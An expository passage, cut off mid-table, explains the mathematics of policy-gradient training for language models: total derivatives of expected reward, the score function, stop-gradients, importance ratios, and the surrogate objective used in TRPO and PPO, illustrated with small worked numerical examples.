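# The total derivative of expected reward and the surrogate gradient used to train language models

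## What is being differentiated when a language model is trained on reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. In this setting, a language model is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a *policy* and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure assigns each response a number called its *reward*, and an optimiser changes $\theta$ slightly so that responses with high rewards become more probable. The process then repeats with the changed policy.

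Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on human preferences between responses, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Early work applied RLHF to continuing and summarising text, as Shen, Luo and colleagues recount in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026); instruction following and chat assistants came later. A newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the model got a sum right. The calculus is the same in both cases because it uses only the numerical reward assigned to each response.

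In supervised learning, the examples exist before training starts, and changing $\theta$ alters only the model's predictions on them. A model trained on reward generates its own examples, so changing $\theta$ alters both the probability of the responses already in the batch and which responses are sampled for the next one. A derivative that counts every way $\theta$ affects an objective is a *total derivative*. Training code usually differentiates a simpler function that treats some quantities that depend on $\theta$ as constants.

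### Expected reward, and two ways to divide a response

The quantity that training should raise is the expected reward, the average reward of responses from the current policy:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a dataset $D$, $y$ is a complete response and $R(x,y)$ is its reward. The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The prompts do not depend on $\theta$, and neither do the rewards as long as the reward model is fixed. The sum runs over every possible response, which is too many to evaluate, so practitioners estimate it with the average reward of a sampled batch.

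One can treat the whole response $y$ as a single action, which the policy chooses once and the reward model scores once. Lambert calls this the bandit view, after the one-step decision problems known as bandits. Alternatively, one can treat each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action. The *state* in which the policy chooses token $t$ is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t=(x,y_{<t})$, and adding the chosen token determines the next state. Lambert calls this the MDP view, after the Markov decision process, the standard formalism for sequences of decisions. The reward normally scores the completed response, so virtually all RLHF implementations weight early and late tokens equally, without the discounting common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

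A factorisation connects the two views:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

The derivative of a log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is the *score function*. The score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens, so the derivative of $J$ is the same whether we treat the response as a whole or token by token. The token view also introduces the *state distribution*, which is how often each state (a prompt plus a partial response) occurs when a given policy generates text. This distribution also depends on $\theta$, because earlier tokens determine which states occur later.

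### A product rule with two terms

The total derivative rule is ordinary calculus. If $f$ depends on $a$ directly, and also through a second quantity $b$ that itself depends on $a$, then

$$\frac{df}{da}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial b}\frac{db}{da}.$$

*Total stochastic gradient algorithms and applications in reinforcement learning* (Parmas, 2019) extends the total derivative rule to random systems by summing over all paths from the parameter to the outcome. When the outcome is an average over samples, a parameter can affect it through the distribution of the samples or through the function being averaged. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) calls a parameter of the distribution distributional and a parameter of the function structural. In a language model, the same $\theta$ can be both.

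Let $z$ be a sample with probability $p_\theta(z)$, and let $f_\theta(z)$ be a function that may also contain $\theta$. Differentiating the average gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_z p_\theta(z)f_\theta(z)=\sum_z f_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z)+\sum_z p_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z).$$

The second sum on the right is an average under $p_\theta$, so one can estimate it by drawing samples. The first is not yet an average of anything, as Shen and colleagues point out for the case of expected reward, because $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(z)$ is not a probability. The repair is the log-derivative identity. Since $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\nabla_\theta p_\theta/p_\theta$, one can write $p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ in place of $\nabla_\theta p_\theta$, and then

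$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta}[f_\theta(z)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f_\theta(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}.$$

The *sampling term* measures how $\theta$ changes the chance of drawing each $z$, and the *direct term* measures how $\theta$ changes the value of $f$ for a given $z$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, state the formula for language-model policies and call it a generalised policy gradient theorem. Schulman, Heess and colleagues stated it earlier, in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015). They note that $p_\theta(z)$ must vary continuously with $\theta$ but need not be continuous in $z$, which is why the method works for tokens. The sample average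 is right on average under mild conditions, but its variance can be high, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) also notes.

For expected reward, $f$ is $R(x,y)$, which contains no $\theta$. The direct term is zero and the sampling term is the whole total derivative:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

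REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) estimates this expression from sampled responses. It multiplies each token's score by the reward of the finished response, so the formula accounts for an early token's effect on all later states without containing a derivative of the state distribution.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, remark that people often ignore the direct term because $f$ often depends on the sample alone. Ignoring it is harmless with a plain reward, but can do harm when $f$ contains the policy's own probabilities, as a penalty for drifting away from a reference model does. Their toy example has both terms. A variable $x$ equals 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is $1-\theta$ in the first case and $1+\theta$ in the second. The average of $f$ is $1+\theta-2\theta^2$, and its derivative, $1-4\theta$, is the sum of the sampling term, $-2\theta$, and the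 direct term, $1-2\theta$. The average peaks at 1.125, when $\theta=1/4$. An optimiser that followed only the direct term would settle at $\theta=1/2$, and one that followed only the sampling term would drive $\theta$ down to 0. The average is 1 at both values.

### Why differentiating the sampled rewards gives zero

Suppose a programmer averages the rewards of a batch and uses automatic differentiation to compute the derivative with respect to $\theta$. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule backwards through the recorded operations of a computation, but it has no derivative to use at the sampling step, where the sampler takes in probabilities and returns an integer, the index of a token. The reward model scores a string of these integers, and the scores enter the average as plain numbers. The computed derivative is therefore exactly zero for a batch of any size. In terms of the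 product rule, the software has correctly computed the direct term, which is zero for $J$.

Although a reward model is itself a neural network, backpropagation from the reward can't reach the language model's parameters directly, because the tokens being scored are sampled. According to PyTorch's manual page *Probability distributions*, direct backpropagation through random samples is impossible, and there are two main ways around this. One is the pathwise method, which rewrites a sample as a smooth function of the parameters $\theta$ and some independent noise. For example, a normal variable is its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal draw. For this method, Schulman and colleagues require the function of interest to vary continuously with $\theta$ when the noise is held fixed. A sampled token doesn't meet this condition, because it jumps from one value to another as $\theta$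 changes.

That leaves the score function. The usual loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}R(x_i,y_i)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where the minus sign is there because optimisers minimise. The rewards are still plain numbers, but $\theta$ now appears in the log-probabilities, and the derivative of $-L$ is a sample estimate of the sampling term. The function is an odd sort of loss. In OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimisation chapter of an online tutorial, the authors warn that it is not a loss function in the sense familiar from supervised learning, because the distribution of the data depends on the parameters. Its gradient equals the gradient of $J$ when the data come from the current policy. Its value does not estimate $J$ at all.

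Implementations rarely multiply the score by the raw reward. The score averages to zero under the policy, since $\sum_z p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta=\nabla_\theta 1=0$, so subtracting from the reward any number that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the average gradient unchanged. If that number is the policy's expected final reward at the current state, the difference estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the sampled token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

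### Importance ratios and stop-gradient

The samples need not come from the current policy. Write $\mu$ for the *rollout policy*, the one that generated them. The *importance ratio* $w=\pi_\theta/\mu$ converts averages under one into averages under the other,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[w(y)\,f(y)\big],$$

provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to every response that $\pi_\theta$ can produce. Training is *on-policy* when $\mu$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same distribution, and *off-policy* when they differ. Lambert describes the usual algorithms as on-policy in derivation and slightly off-policy in practice. A trainer commonly takes one to four gradient steps on each batch, and from the second step onwards the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. This gap is *staleness*. A smaller one exists even when the parameters are identical, because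 the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

In the token view, the token-level ratio at position $t$ is $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\mu(y_t\mid s_t)$. The prefix ratio is the product of the token-level ratios at all positions before $t$, and the suffix ratio is the product at all positions after $t$. The sequence-level ratio is the product over the whole response.

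Multiplying the reward by a probability ratio $w$, instead of a log-probability, also gives a loss whose gradient includes the sampling term. The denominator of $w$ is the probability recorded when the sample was drawn, so only the numerator varies with $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta w=w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. On-policy, $w=1$ and this gradient equals the score. Schulman and colleagues list reward times ratio as an alternative to reward times log-probability.

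The denominator must be treated as a constant. Software does this with a *stop-gradient*, which tells automatic differentiation to keep a quantity's value but treat its derivative as zero; programmers call such a quantity *detached*. With $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for the stop-gradient, the expression $\pi_\theta/\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta)$ has the value 1 and the derivative $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Both $\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, which has no stop-gradient, and $\mathrm{sg}(\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta)$, which has one around the entire ratio, have the value 1 and derivative zero. All three expressions therefore give the same number in the forward pass, but only the first gives a nonzero gradient for training. Foerster and colleagues build their method on an equivalent expression, $\exp(\tau-\mathrm{sg}(\tau))$, where $\tau$ is the log-probability of the sample. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without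 Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) contains the calculation for an $f$ that itself depends on $\theta$, and the result has both terms of the product rule.

One can also detach the ratio $w$ and multiply it by $\log\pi_\theta$. The resulting loss term, $\mathrm{sg}(w)R\log\pi_\theta$, has a different value from $wR$ but the same gradient, $wR\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Zhang and colleagues work out when such pairs remain equivalent for more complicated objectives. A stop-gradient in the code therefore does not by itself mean that part of the gradient is missing.

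The loss of Schulman and colleagues treats the sampled values of $f$ as constants wherever they multiply a log-probability, which is correct for a first derivative. Foerster and colleagues showed that applying the same method again to get a second derivative gives the wrong answer. In their toy example, the true second derivative is $-4$, but the repeated method gives $-2$ because it drops a dependence on $\theta$ that matters only for the second derivative.

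### One choice between two responses

An example with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates all of this. The policy has two possible responses to a single prompt. Response A has reward 1 and probability $p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and response B has reward 0 and probability $1-p$. Let $p=0.8$, so $\theta\approx1.386$.

Expected reward is $J=p\cdot1+(1-p)\cdot0=p$, and the derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, so the total derivative is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. As a check, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the probability of A from 0.8 to about 0.8155.

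The score function gives the same number from samples. The score of A is $1-p=0.2$ and the score of B is $-p=-0.8$.

| | Probability | Reward | Score | Reward × score | Derivative of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.8 | 0 | **0.16** | **0** |

The last column shows what automatic differentiation returns for the sampled rewards. Training on it would never move $\theta$ from 1.386, even though every larger value gives a better policy.

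Subtracting a baseline from the reward changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average. With a baseline of 0.2, both responses yield exactly 0.16, so a single sample gives the exact gradient. With the more usual baseline, the mean reward of 0.8, A yields 0.04 and B yields 0.64. The average is still 0.16, but the variance is nine times what it was with no baseline. Schulman and colleagues recommend the mean as a choice that generally reduces variance, though this example shows that it doesn't always.

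If the samples come from an older policy $\mu$ that chose A half the time, averaging reward times score over them gives $0.5\times0.2=0.10$, which is too small. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio, which is $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for A, brings the average back to $0.5\times1.6\times0.2=0.16$.

One ratio is enough here because there is only one choice. A response of a thousand tokens involves a thousand choices, and $\theta$ affects the final reward through each token's own probability, through the states that earlier tokens lead to and through the tokens that come after. Many common losses, including the surrogate objective that goes back to Kakade and Langford, weight each token by its own ratio and keep the rollout policy's distribution of states. Some add a KL penalty, which depends on $\theta$ and grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. Some use a reward model that developers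 later retrain on the policy's outputs, after which the rewards also depend on $\theta$. For any such loss, we can ask which dependences on $\theta$ it keeps and which it drops.

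## Why is the policy gradient exact at the policy that produced the samples?

The standard formula for the gradient, known as the *policy gradient theorem*, gives the total derivative of expected reward, even though the state distribution depends on $\theta$ and the formula doesn't include the derivative of that distribution. The formula doesn't need this term because each token's expected future reward already includes the token's effect on later states. In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues pointed out the term's absence in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* and called it convenient, because it lets one estimate the gradient by sampling.

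### The theorem for a finite response

Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ passes through the state $s$. A response only grows, so it passes through any given state at most once. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected final reward when the next token at $s$ is $a$ and $\pi$ writes the rest, and let $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected final reward before that choice. The advantage is then $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. The theorem is

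$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The proof needs only the product rule. Write $sa$ for the state that results from adding $a$ to $s$. If $a$ ends the response, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is just the reward, which doesn't contain $\theta$. Otherwise $Q^\pi(s,a)=V^\pi(sa)$. Differentiating $V^\pi(s)$ therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta V^\pi(sa),$$

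where the last gradient is zero if $a$ ends the response. The first sum is the effect of $\theta$ on the choice at $s$, and the second is the effect on all later choices. Now apply the same equation to each $\nabla_\theta V^\pi(sa)$, then to the states after those, and so on. Every round adds the first sum for states one token further along, multiplied by the probability of reaching them. Responses have a maximum length, so the process stops. Starting from the prompts, the accumulated terms are exactly the formula above. Sutton and colleagues unroll the value function in the same way for a general Markov decision process, in which chance can also affect the next state.

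The derivative of $d^\pi$ never appears because the proof counts each change in expected reward at the token whose probability changed. If a change in $\theta$ makes token $a$ more probable at $s$, more responses pass through $sa$ and the states beyond it, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average reward of those responses. For responses of exactly $T$ tokens, $J$ is also the sum of $d^\pi(s)V^\pi(s)$ over the states just before the last token, and differentiating that sum does produce a term with $\nabla_\theta d^\pi$. This term equals everything that the first $T-1$ tokens contribute to the theorem's gradient, so adding it as a correction would count those contributions twice.

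Textbook derivations can also cause confusion. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) splits the log-probability of a sequence into a policy part and a dynamics part, which covers the probability of the next state given the current state and action. It drops the derivative of the dynamics part because $\theta$ doesn't affect it. This is correct for a language model, where the dynamics only append the chosen token. But the state distribution still depends on $\theta$, and the scores of the earlier tokens remain in the sum.

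### Two tokens

Suppose a policy writes two tokens, each of which is either right or wrong. The first is right with probability $p_1=0.5$. The second is right with probability $p_2=0.8$, whatever the first was. The reward is 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise, so

$$J=p_1p_2=0.4,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_1}=p_2=0.8,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_2}=p_1=0.5.$$

The theorem gives the same two derivatives state by state. Raising the probability of "right" lowers the probability of "wrong" by the same amount, so each state contributes its frequency times the difference between their expected rewards.

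| State | Frequency | Expected reward after "right" | Expected reward after "wrong" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8, for $p_1$ |
| First token right | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, for $p_2$ |
| First token wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, for $p_2$ |

The derivative with respect to $p_1$, 0.8, comes entirely from the first token's effect on later states. The first token earns no reward itself and only determines whether the reward is still possible when the second token is written. If the frequencies of later states were held fixed, the derivative with respect to $p_1$ would be zero. The 0.5 is how often the policy reaches a state in which the second token matters.

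This example also shows the double counting. The state "first token right" has frequency $p_1$, which has derivative 1, and its value is 0.8. The product of that derivative and the value is the 0.8 already in the first row of the table, so adding it again would give 1.6.

REINFORCE gives both derivatives without using any of the expected rewards in the table. The response with two right tokens has probability 0.4 and reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. The derivative of the rewarded response's log-probability is $1/p_1=2$ with respect to $p_1$ and $1/p_2=1.25$ with respect to $p_2$. REINFORCE averages the reward times this derivative over all responses, which gives $0.4\times2=0.8$ for $p_1$ and $0.4\times1.25=0.5$ for $p_2$.

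### The performance difference identity

The policy gradient theorem describes a tiny change to one policy. A trainer that reuses a batch has two policies to compare, the rollout policy $\mu$ and the current policy $\pi$. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, state an exact relation between them, the *performance difference identity*, and credit it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Without discounting, it is

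$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\mu(s,a).$$

The states and tokens come from $\pi$, but the advantages are those of $\mu$. For text, the proof is short. In any response $y$, the advantage of each token under $\mu$ is the value $V^\mu$ after the token minus the value before it, and the value after the last token is the reward. When we add up the advantages along the response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving $R(x,y)-V^\mu(x)$. Averaging this over prompts and over responses from $\pi$ gives $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$.

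As a check, let $\mu$ be the two-token policy above and let $\pi$ have $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.9$. Expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.54. Under $\mu$, the first token has advantage $0.8-0.4=0.4$ if it is right and $0-0.4=-0.4$ if it is wrong. After a right first token, the second has advantage 0.2 if it is right and $-0.8$ if it is wrong. After a wrong first token, the second has advantage zero either way. The first token contributes $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.4=0.08$, and the second contributes $0.6\times(0.9\times0.2-0.1\times0.8)=0.06$. The total is 0.14, which equals the increase in expected reward.

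To use the identity in training, one would need to know how often $\pi$ visits each state, and $\pi$ hasn't written any responses yet. The surrogate objective comes from replacing $d^\pi$ with $d^\mu$:

$$L_\mu(\pi)=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,A^\mu(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t\rho_t\,A^\mu(s_t,y_t)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The token-level ratio $\rho_t$ corrects the choice of token at each state, but the states are still those visited by $\mu$. In the example, the surrogate uses 0.5 instead of 0.6 as the frequency of a right first token, so it predicts a gain of 0.13 instead of 0.14.

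Kakade and Langford call this quantity, up to a normalising constant, the policy advantage. They used it to study cautious updates, in which the new policy mixes some other policy, with weight $\alpha$, and the old one, with weight $1-\alpha$, at every state. The change in performance is then a term proportional to $\alpha$ times the policy advantage, plus terms of order $\alpha^2$. If the policy advantage is positive, a small enough $\alpha$ always improves performance, but $\alpha = 1$ can make it much worse.

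### Why the two gradients agree at $\pi=\mu$

The average advantage of the tokens that $\pi$ chooses at $s$ is $g(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)A^\mu(s,a)$. The identity is $\sum_s d^\pi(s)g(s)$ and the surrogate is $\sum_s d^\mu(s)g(s)$, so they differ only in how they weight $g$. When $\pi=\mu$, both sums are zero because $g(s)=0$ at every state, since an advantage is a difference from $\mu$'s average.

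For the gradients, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s\nabla_\theta d^\pi(s)\,g(s)+\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\nabla_\theta g(s),\qquad \nabla_\theta L_\mu=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\,\nabla_\theta g(s).$$

At $\pi=\mu$, the first sum for $J$ vanishes because every $g(s)$ is zero, and the second equals $\nabla_\theta L_\mu$ because the state distributions are the same, so the two gradients are equal. The derivative of the state distribution is generally not zero, but it is multiplied by $g(s)$, which is zero. In the two-token example, the frequency of "first token right" changes at rate 1 as $p_1$ changes. This rate is multiplied by $g=p_2\times0.2-(1-p_2)\times0.8=p_2-0.8$, which is zero at the rollout policy, where $p_2=0.8$, and nonzero at any other $p_2$.

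Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also write the gap between the surrogate and the true change in $J$ as the difference between the averages of $g$ under the two state distributions. Near $\mu$, both $g$ and the difference between the distributions are small, and the gap comes from their product, so it has no first-order part.

The proof requires $\pi$ and $\mu$ to assign the same probabilities. Generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, a discrepancy that Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, call training-inference mismatch. So even at the first gradient step on a fresh batch, $\pi$ and $\mu$ are often only approximately equal.

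### Linear in the probabilities, curved in the parameters

In the formula for $L_\mu$, both $d^\mu$ and $A^\mu$ are fixed numbers, so the surrogate is a weighted sum of the probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$. Expected reward isn't, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive tokens. In the two-token example,

$$L_\mu=0.8\,(p_1-0.5)+0.5\,(p_2-0.8).$$

Up to the constant $J(\mu)=0.4$, this is the plane tangent to the curved surface $p_1p_2$ at $(0.5,\,0.8)$. The surrogate is therefore a first-order approximation of expected reward, but Han and Hu stress that it is linear in the space of policies, not in the space of parameters.

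A language model's probabilities are nonlinear in $\theta$, so the surrogate is too. Suppose one parameter controls both tokens, with $p_1=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta)$ and $p_2=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta+\log4)$. At $\theta=0$ these are 0.5 and 0.8, and $J$ and $L_\mu$ both have the derivative $0.8\times0.25+0.5\times0.16=0.28$. At $\theta=1$, a straight line with this slope gives a gain of 0.28 and the surrogate gives about 0.243, while the true gain is about 0.270. The straight line is closer in this example, so sharing a tangent with $J$ at $\theta=0$ doesn't determine which approximation is better further away. Because the surrogate's gradient with respect to $\theta$ changes as $\theta$ moves, a trainer taking several steps on the surrogate must recompute the gradient at each step.

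The surrogate is linear in the policy's probabilities, so an optimiser that could set each probability separately would maximise it by putting all the probability at each state on the token with the highest advantage. A neural network can't do this because its parameters are shared across states, and improving the choice at common states may worsen it at rare ones. The surrogate weights each state by how often $\mu$ visited it, so a worse choice at a state that $\mu$ rarely reached barely lowers the surrogate, even if $\pi$ now goes there constantly. Optimising the surrogate therefore requires some limit on how far $\pi$ can move from $\mu$.

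### The surrogate in TRPO and PPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) maximises the surrogate subject to such a limit, keeping $\pi$ within a set distance of $\mu$ at every state. The distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Qi and colleagues explain the constraint by showing that the true improvement $J(\pi)-J(\mu)$ is at least the surrogate minus a penalty for the largest difference between the two policies at any state. This lower bound is zero at $\pi=\mu$, and any policy that makes it positive has a higher expected reward than $\mu$. One can then collect new samples from that policy and repeat the step.

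TRPO is hard to scale because its constrained problem requires second-order information. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) keeps the surrogate but replaces the constraint with clipping, which removes the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one beyond a set range. PPO and its variants are now standard for language models, so most RLHF training uses Kakade and Langford's approximation, which replaces the new policy's state distribution with the old policy's.

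Estimating $A^\mu$ at every token would require a second model that predicts the final reward from any partial response. Many language-model trainers avoid this by giving every token in a response the same advantage, the response's reward minus the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Han and Hu show that this substitution changes the average gradient of the unclipped surrogate only by a constant factor. Since $\mu$ generated the rest of the response, the average final reward given $s_t$ and $y_t$ is exactly $Q^\mu(s_t,y_t)$. The group average acts as a baseline. Because it includes the response's own reward, it multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, which a larger learning rate can offset.

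At $\pi=\mu$ the gradient of the loss is exact, but the value of the loss can be misleading as an estimate of improvement, which should be zero there. With a fixed baseline $b$ and responses of $T$ tokens, the average of $(R-b)\sum_t\rho_t$ at $\pi=\mu$ is $T(J(\mu)-b)$, as Li and colleagues note, which is zero only if $b=J(\mu)$. Replacing $\rho_t$ with $\rho_t-1$ makes the average zero for any fixed $b$ and leaves the gradient unchanged.

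### Sequence-level and token-level ratios

An exact gradient is available away from $\mu$ as well. If $w$ is the sequence-level ratio, then $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[wR]$ wherever $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi$ can, and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[w\,R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Although the samples are fixed, this derivative is complete, because $w$ accounts for the whole effect of $\theta$ on which responses appear. Xiao and Zhu also call $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[wR]$ a "surrogate objective", and they evaluate its gradient only at the old parameters. The name makes this expectation easy to confuse with $L_\mu$, but the expectation equals $J$ wherever the condition on $\mu$ holds, whereas $L_\mu$ matches the change in $J$ only to first order at $\mu$.

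Token-level ratios give a different gradient. In the form with the plain reward, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The exact formula multiplies the score of token $t$ by $w$, the product of the prefix ratio, $\rho_t$ and the suffix ratio. The surrogate keeps only $\rho_t$. Dropping the prefix ratio leaves states weighted by how often they occur under $\mu$, and dropping the suffix ratio leaves the expected future reward as that of a response which $\mu$ finishes. When $\pi=\mu$, every ratio is 1, so the two formulas are identical.

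In the example, the old policy $\mu$ is $(0.5,\,0.8)$ and the current policy is $(0.6,\,0.9)$, where the total derivatives of $p_1p_2$ with respect to $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 0.9 and 0.6. The only rewarded response has probability 0.4 under $\mu$ and a sequence-level ratio of $0.54/0.4=1.35$. The exact formula therefore gives $0.4\times1.35/0.6=0.9$ for $p_1$ and $0.4\times1.35/0.9=0.6$ for $p_2$. The token-level ratios, 1.2 and 1.125, instead give $0.4\times1.2/0.6=0.8$ and $0.4\times1.125/0.9=0.5$. These are the derivatives at the old policy, because the surrogate is a plane and its slope is the same everywhere.

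### The variance of a product

The exact formula is rarely used in practice because $w$ is a product of one ratio per token in the response. The slides for Stanford's 2026 lecture *Policy Gradients* warn that this product can become very small or very large for long sequences, and then turn to one ratio per step.

A simple model shows how fast the problem grows. Under $\mu$, a token-level ratio has mean 1. Suppose that its variance is $v$ at every state and that responses have $T$ tokens. Averaging over the last token, then the one before it, and so on back to the first gives a factor of $1+v$ each time, so

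$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w^2]=(1+v)^T.$$

A choice between two tokens that moves from 50:50 to 55:45 has $v=0.01$, because the ratio is 1.1 for one token and 0.9 for the other. After 1,000 such choices, the mean square of $w$ is about 21,000. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of samples by this figure to get the equivalent number of on-policy samples, so 21,000 responses would be equivalent to about one. The median of $w$ is then below 0.01, although its mean is still 1, so most responses contribute almost nothing to the estimate and a few dominate it. With $v=0.001$, the mean square is only 2.7 after 1,000 tokens, but it reaches about 22,000 after 10,000.

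Han and Hu describe the same effect in long agentic traces (records of a model working through a task in many steps), where sequence-level ratios can span several orders of magnitude. An unbiased estimate is of little use if no practical batch size brings it close to its average. Token-level ratios avoid the product, and in the model above each has variance $v$ regardless of response length.

Away from $\mu$, the trainer follows the gradient of the surrogate rather than that of expected reward, and the guarantee of improvement is weaker. Han and Hu note that even when the new policy stays close enough to $\mu$ for the guarantee to hold, it is only guaranteed to be better than $\mu$, the rollout policy. If the trainer has made several updates since the rollout, the current policy may already be better than $\mu$, so the next update can satisfy the guarantee and still reduce expected reward.

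## How large is the error once the policy has moved away from its samples?

Once the policy $\pi$ differs from the rollout policy $\mu$, the surrogate gradient only approximates the total derivative. How good the approximation is depends on the length of the response as well as on how far each token's probability has moved. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write out both gradients for samples from $\mu$. With the sequence-level ratio split at token $t$, they are

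$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t \rho_{<t}\,\rho_t\,\rho_{>t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big],\qquad \nabla_\theta L_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\rho_{<t}$ is the prefix ratio and $\rho_{>t}$ is the suffix ratio. A product with no terms equals 1. The surrogate gradient lacks both ratios.

### What the two factors correct

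Averaging over everything except the state and the token chosen there gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),\qquad \nabla_\theta L_\mu=\sum_s d^\mu(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,a).$$

Both formulas treat the choice of token at $s$ correctly. The prefix ratio corrects how often each partial response occurs by turning $d^\mu$ into $d^\pi$. The suffix ratio turns $Q^\mu$ into $Q^\pi$, because averaging the rewards of $\mu$'s continuations with weights $\rho_{>t}$ gives the average reward of $\pi$'s continuations.

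In the two-token example, where $\mu$ has $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.8$ and $\pi$ has $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.9$, each derivative lacks exactly one factor.

| Derivative with respect to | Surrogate | Prefix ratio | Suffix ratio | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 | 0.9 |
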